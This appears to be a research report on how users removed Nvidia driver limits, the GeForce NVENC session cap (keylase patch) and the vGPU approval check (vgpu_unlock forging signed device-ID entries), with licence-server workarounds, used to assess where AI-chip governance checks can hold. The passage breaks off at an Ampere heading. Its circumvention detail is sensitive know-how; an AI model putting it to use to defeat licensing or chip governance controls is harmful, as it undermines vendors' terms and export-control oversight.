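# How users removed Nvidia driver limits on encoding, virtual GPUs and passthrough, and what this predicts for governance checks in drivers

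## How Nvidia's driver decides what a card may do

A graphics card is a circuit board built around a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Games use GPUs to draw images, and GPUs also train and run most of today's AI models. Nvidia, the market leader, sells GeForce cards to consumers and more expensive professional cards for workstations and data centres. The two lines often use the same chips. Programs use a card through its driver, software that Nvidia writes and the buyer installs on the host, the computer that contains the card.

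That position lets Nvidia restrict functions that the hardware could perform. Over the past decade or so, users have removed three such restrictions from GeForce cards, partly with patches, which are unofficial changes to Nvidia's software. Their experience matters outside gaming and video work because policy researchers have proposed governance checks for AI chips. These are restrictions or reports, built into a chip or its software, that would enforce a public rule such as an export control. How well any of these measures holds depends a good deal on where it runs and who controls that place.

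### From the program to the silicon

Since its Kepler generation of 2012, Nvidia has put a separate video-encoding circuit, NVENC, on its GPUs. According to Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note*, this circuit works independently of the cores that draw graphics, so a game can use all of those cores during encoding. A request to encode a video, such as a recording of a game, passes through a library, a kernel module and the card's firmware to reach NVENC.

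The library is an ordinary file that the driver's installer copies onto the host's disk. Nvidia's *NVENC Video Encoder API Programming Guide* describes how a recording program uses it. The program loads the library, gets a table of the available functions, and opens a session, which is one video stream being encoded. It receives a handle, a reference it must supply with every later call. It then chooses a video format and quality settings, sets aside memory for the input pictures and compressed output, and sends frames until it closes the session. Opening the session is the natural point for a refusal, because a program can do nothing further without a handle.

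This part of the driver runs in user space, with no more privileges than the program that loaded it. Nvidia ships it only in compiled form, which makes it laborious to read but not hard to replace, because the file sits on the owner's disk and the owner's operating system loads it. For example, Gu, Valdez and colleagues loaded modified libraries to watch what Nvidia's closed components were doing in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the security of Nvidia's data-centre cards.

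Some operations are off limits to a library because the operating system reserves them for its core, the kernel. For these the driver has a second part, the kernel module, which runs inside the kernel. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe how the two divide the work. The library handles most requests and passes on only those that need the system's privileges, such as mapping memory. One thing the kernel module maps is a window onto the card's own control registers. Once that window exists, the library can send work to the card without going through the kernel at all:

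1. It writes the commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the buffer's address and length.
3. It writes a number to a register on the card, known as the doorbell.
4. The card fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to the right circuit.

Yan and colleagues traced CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, and did not look at video encoding. If encoding follows the same path, a check in the kernel module can act while a program sets up its work, but not as each frame is encoded.

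The owner controls the kernel module too, at least on Linux. Nvidia published the module's source code in 2022 and now installs the published version by default. It supports Blackwell and later cards only in that version, and it gives advanced users directions for building their own copy. Even the closed version, according to Nvidia's documentation for a 2022 release, combined a compiled core with an interface layer that had to be compiled for the owner's kernel. Nvidia opened only the kernel module, while the libraries above it and the firmware below it stayed the same, and it requires all the parts to come from the same release.

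Yan and colleagues used this freedom to rewrite the kernel module so that it paused the program at each write to the doorbell, read out the commands on their way to the card, and then let the write proceed. The card worked as usual under the altered driver. They wanted to measure performance, but their experiment also shows directly that whoever administers the machine controls the kernel module.

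Below the kernel module, the request leaves the host. Cards from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards have a small processor called the GPU System Processor, or GSP. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to run on the host's processor. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces a note in which Nvidia describes its driver as split between the host and the GSP. Some former driver code is therefore now firmware, which is software that runs on the card's own processors. The encoder also has firmware, which contains the algorithm that keeps the video to its target bitrate.

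The GSP's firmware files come with the driver and sit on the owner's disk next to the library. Gu and colleagues report that on the H100, a data-centre card, a security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on the firmware before starting it. Only the holder of Nvidia's secret key can produce a valid signature, so the owner can delete the file or replace it with another that Nvidia has signed but, unlike with the library, cannot run an edited copy. Much of this account is inferred from intercepted messages and Nvidia's patents and talks, because Nvidia keeps the GPU side closed.

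The chip comes last. NVENC compresses the frames and writes the stream to memory, where the program collects it. Nobody can rewire the circuit after it leaves the factory. The factory can also store data in the chip that software can't change later. For example, each H100 has a unique identity key burned into fuses during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues report that only one processor on the card can access it.

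The host's owner therefore ultimately controls the library and the kernel module, while Nvidia controls the signed firmware and the silicon, so the boundary lies roughly at the edge of the card. Nvidia's engineers design on this basis when the stakes are high. Confidential computing, an H100 feature that protects data from the machine's operator, is designed on the assumption that an adversary may control the host's operating system and may even try to load different firmware onto the card.

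### Why one chip sells at several prices

The incentive for these limits is commercial. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* compares two cards that use the same chip, the GB202, which has 192 streaming multiprocessors (roughly equivalent to processor cores). The GeForce RTX 5090 has 170 of them enabled, and the professional RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 188, about 11% more. The professional card has 96 GB of memory against 32 GB, but both have the same theoretical memory speed, 1.8 terabytes a second. The professional card costs considerably more than the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999 according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*.

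Manufacturing defects are part of the explanation. A chip of 750 square millimetres is seldom flawless, but by switching off the faulty units, the maker can sell chips it would otherwise scrap. Neither of the two cards uses all 192 multiprocessors.

The rest of the explanation is pricing. A chip is very expensive to design and comparatively cheap to copy, and buyers differ greatly in what they will pay. A film studio would pay several times what a student can afford for the same card, so a single price would either lose Nvidia the student or give up most of what the studio would have paid. Economists call the usual remedy versioning, which means selling a cheap version and an expensive one, and making sure the studio has a reason not to buy the cheap one. Creating that reason is the difficult part, and it explains why Nvidia restricts functions such as encoding dozens of streams at once or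 sharing a card among many virtual machines, which matter little to most people who play games at home and a lot to businesses.

Nvidia has several ways to limit what each version of a chip can do, and the firmest is to disable circuits permanently. According to TechPowerUp's *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 Suprim SOC Review*, the RTX 5090 has three of the chip's four encoders enabled, and Nvidia's *New GeForce RTX 50 Series GPUs Double Creative Performance* also gives three. Makers commonly disable circuits by blowing fuses on the chip, after which no update or patch can restore them. However, the maker has to choose these limits before it sells the card, and disabling encoders slows encoding without limiting the number of streams. Nvidia says NVENC can switch between several videos with negligible loss of performance, so a cap on the number of streams has to come from code.

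The code that enforces a limit can run in firmware, where Nvidia can make it as fine-grained as it likes and the owner cannot edit it as long as the signature check holds. It can also run in the driver on the host, which is the easiest place to put it. The driver already reads a model number from each card, so a few lines of code can make a function depend on that number. Nvidia can then tighten, relax or drop the rule in its next driver release without changing cards already sold, but the rule sits on a machine that the buyer controls.

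Licence terms involve no code. The buyer agrees not to use the product in a certain way and risks a legal claim by breaking that agreement. A large company with a legal department will usually take such a clause seriously, but a hobbyist probably will not. Nvidia also combines the two approaches by selling licences for its card-sharing software and requiring machines that use it to obtain their licence from an Nvidia licence system.

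### Virtual machines, passthrough and vGPU

Two of the three cases involve virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems and programs. They run on a real computer, called the host, and the software that creates and runs them is called a hypervisor. Whoever administers the host controls the hypervisor, and so decides what hardware each virtual machine appears to have.

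An architects' office might own one server with two Nvidia cards. Four employees connect to it from cheap laptops, and the hypervisor gives each of them a virtual machine. One makes animations and needs a whole card, while the other three draw plans and need a graphics card only now and then.

The office gives the animator's virtual machine sole use of a physical card, an arrangement called passthrough. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* (2024) specifies that in this mode only the Nvidia driver inside that virtual machine can access the card. The other three employees cannot use it, even when the animator is away.

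The three draughtsmen share the second card through vGPU, Nvidia's licensed software for dividing one physical card among several virtual machines. A component on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, divides the card. If the card has 24 GB of memory, each virtual machine might get a fixed 8 GB, and the three usually take turns using the card's processing cores for short periods. Each virtual machine has its own Nvidia driver, and its share looks to the user much like a card of their own.

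In both arrangements, an Nvidia driver runs inside the virtual machine and gets most of its information about the computer around it through the hypervisor. In the office, the same people run the hypervisor and use the virtual machines, but in a public cloud the customer controls the driver and the cloud company controls the hypervisor.

### Three kinds of restriction

The three restrictions differ in what the software checks before refusing a request. The grouping below is this report's, not Nvidia's.

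A *limit on quantity* counts something and blocks anything beyond a set number. The example here is the cap on simultaneous video encodes. All the GeForce cards in one computer share a fixed number of sessions (twelve, in Nvidia's current documentation), while professional cards can run as many as the hardware can handle.

A *check of identity* depends on which card is in use. Nvidia's vGPU software supports only models on an approved list, which in January 2024 contained professional cards and no GeForce cards. Users got round this by making GeForce cards appear to be related professional models.

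A *check of surroundings* depends on the environment the card is in. For years Nvidia's GeForce driver would not start the card if it detected a virtual machine. This blocked passthrough, so users hid the signs of the virtual machine from the driver.

Each kind of check relies on a different fact from a different source. A limit on quantity needs an accurate count, which the vendor's own code can keep. A check of identity needs the card's model number to reach the code that reads it unaltered. A check of surroundings is the weakest in principle, because the evidence about the host comes from the host. The categories overlap. The cap on encodes includes a small identity check, because the driver must determine whether the card is a GeForce or a professional model before it can decide whether to count.

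## Limits on quantity and the cap on simultaneous video encodes

Someone who streams a game while recording it often needs two encoding sessions, one for the broadcast and one for the file. A home media server needs a session for each film it converts for a phone or television, so a large household can need half a dozen. Until 2020, Nvidia limited GeForce owners to two sessions at a time. It has since raised the limit to twelve but has never removed it.

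In its application note for NVENC, Nvidia presents the cap as a licensing policy, separately from the hardware's capabilities. It calls cards without a fixed limit "qualified" and cards that share an allowance of 12 sessions per system "non-qualified". GeForce cards are non-qualified.

Nvidia gives the example of a computer with one Quadro RTX 4000, a qualified professional card, and three GeForce cards. The Quadro can run N sessions, where N depends on its encoder and memory. The three GeForce cards can run 12 in total, so the computer can run N + 12. If the owner removed two of the GeForce cards, the total would still be N + 12.

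The cap is a number in software. With a physical limit, three cards should handle about three times as many streams as one, because each card has its own encoding circuit and memory. An encoder has no information about the sessions open on a neighbouring card, so something else has to keep a count across all the cards to hold the total at 12. The obvious candidate is the driver, which manages every Nvidia card in the computer.

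Nvidia probably had a commercial reason to limit sessions per computer rather than per card. With a per-card limit, a video company could run more sessions by adding cheap GeForce cards to a server. Under a per-computer limit, the extra cards add no sessions.

### How much video one encoder can handle

Nvidia publishes the speed of a single encoder on 1080p video, in frames per second, at several presets. P1 is the fastest and P7 gives the best picture. Ordinary video runs at 30 frames per second, so dividing the published speed by 30 gives the number of live streams one encoder could handle. The table shows this number for H.264, a widely used video format, on two GeForce cards several generations apart. The figures for the older card, the GTX 1060, come from an Nvidia note that still covered it.

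| Preset and tuning | GTX 1060: frames per second | GTX 1060: 1080p streams | RTX 5070 Ti: frames per second | RTX 5070 Ti: 1080p streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, low latency | 667 | 22 | 977 | 32 |
| P3, high quality | 398 | 13 | 708 | 23 |
| P5, high quality | 327 | 10 | 317 | 10 |
| P7, high quality | 250 | 8 | 227 | 7 |

These are upper bounds, because Nvidia measured at the highest clock speeds and a real program may run short of memory first. The newer card is slightly slower at the two slowest presets, presumably because its encoder does more work on each frame.

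The old cap was far below these figures. Two 1080p streams take 60 frames per second, which is 24% of what the GTX 1060 can encode at its slowest setting in the table and 9% at its fastest. The cap of 12 is much closer to what the hardware can do. Twelve streams take 360 frames per second, which one encoder on the RTX 5070 Ti cannot reach at P5 or P7, so at those settings the encoder's speed would limit the number of streams before the cap did.

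The cap still matters on a card with several encoders, because the driver automatically spreads sessions across them. If its three encoders match the speed of those in the RTX 5070 Ti, an RTX 5090 could carry 22 streams even at P7, so a cap of 12 leaves almost half of that capacity unused.

Reports from users and the press roughly agree with this arithmetic. In the forum thread *Fix for Driver Signing on Windows 11 24H2*, the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti put its capacity at 23 streams from 1080p sources and 11 from 4K. Nvidia's figures for the RTX 3090, from the same generation, work out to 20 streams at P3 and 28 at P1 with high-quality tuning. Shilov, in *Hack Boosts Video Encoding For Nvidia's Consumer GPUs*, reported that Nvidia had once said some professional Turing cards could handle 11 high-quality or 17 low-latency streams. He thought the best GeForce cards of that generation could plausibly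 do about as well, though Nvidia then limited them to three.

Disabled encoders are a separate limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* reports that the AD102 chip has three encoders, all active on the professional RTX 6000 Ada but only two active on the GeForce RTX 4090. At the speed Nvidia gives for this generation, two encoders could handle 14 H.264 streams at P7 and three could handle 21. Removing the session cap lets an RTX 4090 owner use both active encoders fully but does not enable the third.

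### How the patch got past the cap

In April 2015, a user of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video, reported that it had failed to open an encoding session. crocus (2015), in *OpenEncodeSessionEx failed*, explained that Nvidia limited GeForce cards, and every other model not on its approved list, to two simultaneous sessions per system.

Most people came to use a patch called *nvidia-patch*, which the account keylase publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its introductory README page links to an earlier article in Russian as the "original research behind this patch". The project is probably about ten years old. Ecosyste.ms' *Snawoot/nvidia-patch*, an open-source catalogue entry, gives July 2016 as the creation date of a copy belonging to Snawoot, one of the main early contributors.

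The patch makes a small change to the encoding library, the file through which programs request a session. According to *nvidia-patch*, the patch first backs up the original file so that the user can undo the change. The library normally rejects new sessions once the limit is reached, but the altered version opens them anyway. Evidently no later check blocks them.

The library's source code is closed, so this account rests partly on how patched computers behave. The best evidence comes from containers, which package a program with its own copies of the files it needs. A container uses the host's kernel, including Nvidia's kernel module, but can load its own version of a library. According to the project's README, the patch works inside a container even when the host's driver is unmodified. The library that the program loads must therefore enforce the cap, and the kernel module does not repeat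 the check.

Windows has separate libraries for 64-bit and 32-bit programs, and before driver version 440.97 the patch altered only the 64-bit library. The cap still applied to 32-bit programs unless a 64-bit program had already exceeded it, in which case the higher limit applied to every program until the computer restarted. Each library apparently enforced the cap separately but used a figure that all programs shared, so an altered library could raise that figure for the rest.

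The keylase patch removes the cap without changing the card's firmware, but some users had assumed that the cap was set where they could not change it. When Veeramachaneni (2018), in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC*, asked for help on FFmpeg's mailing list, Dennis Mungai replied that Nvidia had set the limit in the firmware, and recommended the patch in the same message. The patch could not have worked if he had been right.

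Altering one file was enough because the only effective check was in the library, which the owner can edit. Nvidia would have had trouble moving this rule onto the card, because firmware can count the sessions on its own card but has to get the total for the whole computer from the host, where the owner could falsify it.

### What it took to keep the patch working

Nvidia releases new drivers often, and installing one replaces the patched library, so the user has to apply the patch again. The old patch may not work on the new file, because the code it changes may have moved. The keylase project therefore keeps a separate entry for each driver version. One older copy of its README lists 68 Linux versions, from 375.39 to 450.57. For the last 33, the project also offers a patch for NvFBC, a screen-capture function that Nvidia likewise reserved for professional cards.

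Supporting Windows roughly doubled the work because each driver has two encoding libraries, and each needs its own patch. An early README, *Nvidia drivers patch for Windows*, covered only 64-bit Windows 10 and described the support as experimental. By spring 2024, *NVENC and NvFBC patches for Windows Nvidia drivers* covered Windows 7 to 11 and several server editions, with separate tables of driver versions for each group.

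On Windows, some of Nvidia's game-streaming software checks for tampering by verifying the library's digital signature, and an altered file fails. This check also runs on the host, and the project documents a change to the computer's settings that bypasses it.

The patch became much easier to use when TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, added it to NVCleanstall, its tool for customizing Nvidia driver installations. A user suggested the idea in a forum thread, *add checkbox to automatically install Nvenc patch*, and the developer adopted it in version 1.15, released shortly before March 2023. Windows users could then remove the cap by ticking a box. The risk of a mismatch remained, and users in the same thread soon reported that the installer was closing unexpectedly, in one case with a driver released around that time. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*, a change in Nvidia's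 drivers later broke the option, and version 1.16 fixed it. Version 1.17 dropped the "experimental" label in late 2024.

Failures continued after that. In early 2025 a user with Windows 10 and Windows 11 on the same computer reported in *error applying nvenc patch input buffer data mismatch* that the patch step failed on Windows 10 but worked on Windows 11. The error suggests that the tool checks whether the library contains the expected code and stops if it does not. That is safer than changing an unfamiliar file, but it leaves the cap in place.

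A patch that applied without errors could still cause trouble. Some users of OBS Studio, a streaming and recording program, found that the patched encoder occasionally crashed, which also crashed OBS. OBS could not prevent this, so one user asked its developers to show an error message suggesting that the library might have been altered. Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, a list of reports compiled in early 2025, includes one of an operating system crash after running 16 copies of FFmpeg and another of an RTX 3060 that reached only nine sessions. Neither report proves that the patch was at fault, since a heavily loaded card can fail for other reasons. Nvidia has no reason to help in such cases, so users depend on volunteers.

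There have never been many of those volunteers. In the spring of 2019, Snawoot added most of the new driver versions. In November 2021, tytan652 asked Arch Linux, a version of Linux with a large collection of user-made packages, to delete the package built on the keylase patch because the project no longer had a maintainer (*Deletion Request for nvidia-utils-keylase*, 2021). Tytan652 offered packages based on a rival tool, nvlax, instead. The nvlax README calls it a *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher*. It finds the part of the library to change by analysing the structure of the code, while the keylase patch looks for a fixed pattern. Nvlax's developer hoped this method would keep the tool working from one driver to the next.

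The keylase project revived anyway. By late 2024 one contributor, jailuthra, was adding nearly all the new Linux versions, and another, ramhaidar, was doing the same for Windows. They were fairly quick, with jailuthra submitting patches for Linux drivers 550.127.08 and 550.142 about a week after users asked for them. In early 2025, jailuthra opened a request headed "New maintainer needed". Around the same time, abbaccadd0 complained in *request to change nvenc repository* that keylase had become slow to update, and asked TechPowerUp to let NVCleanstall use ramhaidar's copy instead.

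### How the cap rose from 2 to 12

Nvidia raised the cap four times while volunteers maintained the patch. A later section considers whether the patch influenced these decisions.

| Cap | From | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2015 or earlier | |
| 3 | June 2020 | |
| 5 | March 2023 | some MX-series laptop chips |
| 8 | January 2024 | GTX 1630, still limited to 3 |
| 12 | December 2025 | |

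Nvidia did little to publicize any of the increases. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) credits a Reddit user with spotting the first. The limit in Nvidia's public table of encoder features had gone from 2 to 3, and an archived copy showed the old figure still there two weeks earlier.

Tom's Hardware found the rise to five simultaneous encodes in the same table. It applied to dozens of products from about the previous eight years, and Nvidia had not changed the number of active encoders on any of them. According to TechPowerUp, the release notes for driver 531.61, released soon afterwards, mentioned the new limit only for the RTX 40 series.

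Posters in *nvidia geforce gpus now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024), a thread on the forum of the media-server program Emby, said Nvidia next raised the cap in January 2024, to eight sessions. Some learned of the change only that September, and one still remembered a cap of two. The low-end GTX 1630 stayed at three, so the driver can set different caps for different GeForce models. Nvidia can therefore use the cap to separate its cheap consumer cards from one another as well as from the professional line.

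The latest increase came to light in much the same way. In December 2025 a customer of vMix, which makes software for live video production, reported on the company's forum that a GeForce card now allowed twelve sessions. vMix's *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* says that staff found no mention of the change in the release notes for driver 591.44. They tested the claim with recordings and streams on an RTX 5070, and all twelve encodes worked. They also warned owners of older cards such as the RTX 2060 not to expect twelve streams at high resolutions and frame rates.

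Nvidia's documentation changed very little as the limit rose. Its application note for version 12.0 of the video development kit gave a limit of three and a worked example of N + 3, and the note for version 12.1 used nearly the same words with a limit of five. Later editions replaced the number with 8 and then 12. The owner of a GTX 1060 went from two allowed sessions to eight on the same card, which confirms that the limit had little to do with the encoder.

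### The patch in late 2026

It is unclear who, if anyone, now maintains the keylase project, but interest in it continued after the call for a new maintainer in early 2025. In *HOWTO: Keylase Nvidia Patch*, a thread on the forum of TrueNAS, an operating system for storage servers, users discussed how to apply the patch under TrueNAS 25.10, a version from autumn 2025. One explained the method for earlier versions but was not sure it still worked. Copies such as ramhaidar's could also continue without the original, since anyone with the necessary skill can add an entry for a new driver.

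If updates to the patch stop, it will still work with the drivers it already covers. Users will then have to choose between the patch and newer drivers, which bring bug fixes and support for newer cards. Someone with a media server and an old card might keep the same driver for years, but someone who also plays new games on the computer probably would not.

Fewer people now need the patch. Even in late 2024, when the cap was eight, the RTX 3080 Ti owner in the TechPowerUp thread said they applied it "out of habit more than anything". With a cap of twelve, the patch still helps mainly people who run many streams at fast presets or own cards with two or three encoders.

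## Checks of identity and the unlocking of virtual GPUs

A single library enforces the cap on video encodes, so users can remove the cap by changing one file. Nvidia protects vGPU, its licensed software for sharing a card among virtual machines, more thoroughly. The driver checks twice whether the card is an approved model, and the second check uses encryption. Jonathan Johansson's vgpu_unlock, a free project published in early 2021, got GeForce cards past both checks. It and its successors work on most cards from the Maxwell generation (mid-2010s) through Turing (2018), but not on newer GeForce cards.

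### What a share of a card includes

An administrator who divides a card with vGPU chooses a type of share for the virtual machines. The type determines the amount of memory, the displays a user can have and the licence the customer must buy. Krutav Shah, who wrote the documentation for vgpu_unlock, listed four series of types in *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* (2021), on which the table is based.

| Series | Intended use | Display limit | Licence |
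|---|---|---|---|
| A | Single applications for remote users | One, at 1280 × 1024 | vApps |
| B | Ordinary office work | Two, up to 5K, at 45 frames per second or fewer | vPC |
| C | Computing without graphics | One, up to 4K | vCS |
| Q | Professional workstations | Four, up to 8K | vDWS |

A Quadro RTX 6000, a professional card with 24 GB of memory, can hold 24 shares of 1 GB, 12 of 2 GB or 8 of 3 GB. By default all the shares on a card must be the same size, but they can belong to different series, so an office worker's B share and a designer's Q share can run on the same chip. The differences between the series therefore come mostly from software, and Nvidia uses them to charge again, at different prices, for hardware it has already sold.

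### Which cards Nvidia approves

The 2026 edition of vGPU, release 20, supports 20 cards on VMware's hypervisor, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software R595 for VMware vSphere Release Notes*. They range from the Tesla T4, a Turing card for data centres, to the server editions of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The list includes no GeForce cards, and it omits some professional cards too, since its only Blackwell models are server editions.

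Supporting vGPU on a card costs Nvidia money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* explains that businesses expect vGPU to work with their professional programs, so Nvidia has to test it with the companies that make them. Nvidia has little reason to do this for dozens of gaming cards. In *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply signed "Simon" similarly said that vGPU includes software on both the host and the virtual machine, some of which takes continuing effort to maintain, and predicted that it would never come to consumer cards.

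These costs explain why the list is short, but not why the driver refuses every other card. Nvidia could let GeForce owners try vGPU without promising support, as the questioner in the forum thread asked. Refusing them makes more sense as a way to protect the price of professional cards.

### Approval and the licence

A customer has to pass two separate checks. The driver on the host tests whether the card is approved, and the Nvidia driver inside each virtual machine requests a licence for that machine over the network.

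In the setup Shah described in 2021, the customer ran Nvidia's licence server on one of its own computers. Nvidia supplied a licence file tied to that computer's network address, and the administrator entered the server's address in each virtual machine. Release 20 no longer works with that server software and requires the newer NVIDIA License System. According to the guide for Proxmox, a virtualization platform popular with owners of home servers, a virtual machine without a licence has only restricted use of its share of the GPU. The licence request fails if the virtual machine's clock is wrong.

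The approval check and the licence check are separate. A company with an approved card still has to buy licences, and a GeForce owner who gets past the approval check still faces the licence check in the virtual machines. Users of vgpu_unlock often confused the two. Ecosyste.ms' *DualCoder/vgpu_unlock issues and pull requests*, a catalogue of questions and reports from the project's page, includes one user's question about whether a licence was still necessary after unlocking and another's about whether the tool would remove the licence requirement from a Tesla M10, a card Nvidia had already approved.

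The project itself deals only with approval. Its users could apply to Nvidia for a free 90-day evaluation, which gave them both the driver and temporary licences. Other hobbyists found ways round the licence. *NVIDIA vGPU with the GRID 15.0 driver*, a December 2022 guide by PolloLoco, suggested making a vGPU appear to a Windows virtual machine as an ordinary Quadro card, so that the machine could use a driver that needs no licence. The guide's later edition drops this method and recommends replacing Nvidia's licence server with one that the owner runs. Both methods rely on the owner controlling the virtual machine's whole environment, including the licence server.

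### How vgpu_unlock changes a card's identity

Nvidia's driver recognizes an approved card by its device ID, the model number that the card reports to the computer. The README of *vgpu_unlock* (2021) notes that some GeForce and Quadro cards contain the same chip as an approved Tesla, Nvidia's name at the time for its data-centre cards, and argues that the restriction on those cards exists only in software. The project therefore replaces the device ID that the driver reads with that of the approved Tesla.

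Two background programs on the host run the first check by requesting the card's device ID from the driver's kernel module. vgpu_unlock intercepts the reply and replaces the ID with that of an approved card. The programs then offer the types of virtual GPU that the approved card would have.

The kernel module runs the second test when a virtual machine starts. It reads two values from the card and looks up the first in two tables, one for approved cards and one for all others. The matching entry contains encrypted data and a signature. The module uses the second value as a key to verify the signature and then decrypt the data, which contains a device ID. It starts the vGPU only if the entry is in the approved table, the signature is valid and the device ID belongs to an approved card.

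Johansson added his code to the kernel module's interface layer, which Nvidia had to supply as source code. The module's compiled core reads the card through that layer, so his code can read both values as they pass. It uses them to make a new entry in which the GeForce card has the approved sibling's device ID, signs the entry and adds it to the approved table. The kernel module's test then runs unmodified, and the card passes.

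The README says that the kernel module performs "magical operations" on the card before reading the two values, and that nobody on the project really knew what this part of the test did. They did not need to know, because the operations leave the key where the owner's code can read it.

### Why the signature did not help

The signature failed because Nvidia used a message authentication code, in which one secret key both creates and verifies signatures. Such a code lets two parties who trust each other detect changes that an outsider makes to their messages. But the kernel module had to verify the list on the owner's computer, so the key had to be there too, and anyone who found it could forge entries.

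A digital signature separates verifying from signing, because the driver would hold only a public key, which can verify an entry but not sign one. Johansson could not then have signed a new entry, but he could still have replaced the public key with his own or altered the kernel module to skip the check, much as the keylase patch alters the encoding library. To protect a list, the vendor has to keep the signing key to itself and run the check somewhere the owner can't edit. The firmware check on the H100 meets both conditions, while the vGPU check met neither.

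A simple list of device IDs would have been much easier to find and change than Nvidia's design, which required Johansson to work out how the tables and the encryption fitted together. But he had to do this only once, and afterwards anyone could download the result.

His approach may also have been more durable than removing the test, because it looks for data that the kernel module needs to work, not for a fixed piece of code that might move in the next release. Shah reported success with driver branches from 440 to 460.

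### What the unlocked cards could do

Changing a card's device ID does not add hardware. PolloLoco tested the guide on an RTX 2080 Ti, a GeForce card with 11 GB of memory that takes on the identity of a Quadro RTX 6000, which has 24 GB. The driver therefore offers up to 24 shares of 1 GB, although the card has less than half the memory they would need.

The first README of *vgpu_unlock* required an approved Tesla with the same chip. Shah then proposed a change, listed on Ecosyste.ms, that gave all cards of one generation the same vGPU types. A later README required only a Tesla of the same generation, but still recommended one with the same chip for the best results.

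Shah suggested using an unlocked card to run a virtual machine for a friend to play games on, or to run Windows inside Linux with proper graphics. He also warned against using the tool in production. Programs that draw with OpenGL, a graphics system common in professional software, were unstable or slow with Q shares. Nvidia designed vGPU for cards without a monitor, so someone with a single card lost the picture on their own screen. To fix this, volunteers made a "merged driver" that combines the vGPU software with the normal GeForce driver, but it was unclear whether the host could still use the card for general computing.

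The tool also worked only on Linux with KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Tom's Hardware concluded that this made it useless for most people, and doubted the quality of any remote-desktop business built on it. Its users were mainly hobbyists with home servers, few of whom would otherwise have bought a data-centre card.

### Successors and later drivers

Johansson's original version soon fell behind new drivers. Ecosyste.ms shows a proposed fix for later Nvidia drivers that had gone more than a year without being accepted or rejected. According to *VGPU Unlock*, a page from Open-IOV, a group that documents GPU virtualization, several forks (copies that other people develop separately) became faster and more up to date.

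The main one is a rewrite in the Rust programming language by the developer mbilker. It replaces the part that changes the answer given to the background programs. For the kernel module, *Rust-based vgpu_unlock* tells users to apply the original project's patches. The rewrite also lets the owner change the properties of each share, including its memory, resolution and frame rate limit, so one virtual machine can have 4 GB and two others 2 GB each. Nvidia's paying customers on VMware could not mix sizes like this on one card before the third update to vSphere 8.

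Other volunteers adapted Nvidia's newer drivers. In early 2022 LIL'pingu, a member of the project's chat group, got a driver from the 510 branch working on most consumer cards, according to *NVIDIA vGPU with the 510 driver* (2022). In December 2022 PolloLoco published a patch for vGPU 15.0 two days after Nvidia released it. A later edition of PolloLoco's guide, *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, covers 18 releases from 14.2 to 17.5. Each patch works with only one driver version, so these volunteers had to keep making new ones, as the maintainers of the encoding patch do.

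Changes to Linux added to that work. Shah wrote that kernels newer than 5.10 needed further patches and that 5.13 did not seem to work at all. In a comment under the Tom's Hardware article, a reader who tried the tool with a 2023 driver reported that the kernel module failed to compile.

In release 17.0, Nvidia dropped support for Pascal, the generation of the GTX 1080, including its professional cards. Owners of the Tesla P4, which Nvidia had sold for vGPU, had to either stay on release 16 or restore the list of share types from the older release and use the hobbyists' patch, which was intended for cards Nvidia had never approved.

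### The disagreement over GA102

Sources disagree about whether the tool ever supported Ampere, which followed Turing in consumer cards. In 2021, Tom's Hardware listed five supported chips, including GA102, the Ampere chip in the GeForce RTX 3080 and 3090. PolloLoco's 2022 guide excludes "every officially unsupported Ampere GPU" and all GeForce cards of the next generation, Ada Lovelace. The guide's later edition warns in capital letters that RTX 30 and RTX 40 cards will not work.

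The later accounts are right. Notebookcheck, which also covered the project in 2021, credits its list of supported chips to the project's GitHub page, so the press was probably repeating the developers' list rather than reporting its own tests. By December 2021, Shah wrote that Ampere was not supported. The project's later README called Ampere support "a work in progress".

Shah's description of a test with an RTX 3090 suggests how GA102 got onto the list. The host accepted the card and gave a virtual machine a share of it, but the virtual machine crashed as soon as its Nvidia driver started. The identity change therefore seems to have worked on the host, and someone who stopped testing at that point could reasonably have counted the chip as supported. Ecosyste.ms collected similar reports from other users, including a Windows crash with an RTX 3080 and an error with an RTX 3090. Requests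 for Ampere and RTX 4090 support were still open when it compiled the reports.

PolloLoco's word "officially" matters because vGPU works on approved Ampere cards. Proxmox tested it on an RTX A5000, a professional card that also uses GA102. The GA102 design can therefore run vGPU, so something else stops the GeForce versions from running it. The table combines Shah's list of chips with PolloLoco's notes on which consumer cards work.

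| Generation | Consumer cards | Example of an approved card | Unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | GTX 900 series | Tesla M60 | Works, except on the GTX 970 |
| Pascal | GTX 10 series | Tesla P40 | Works |
| Volta | Titan V | Tesla V100 | Listed, but the later README calls it untested |
| Turing | GTX 16 and RTX 20 series | Quadro RTX 6000 | Works |
| Ampere | RTX 30 series | RTX A6000 | Does not work |
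| Ada Lovelace | RTX 40 series | RTX 6000 Ada | Does not work |

### What changed with Ampere

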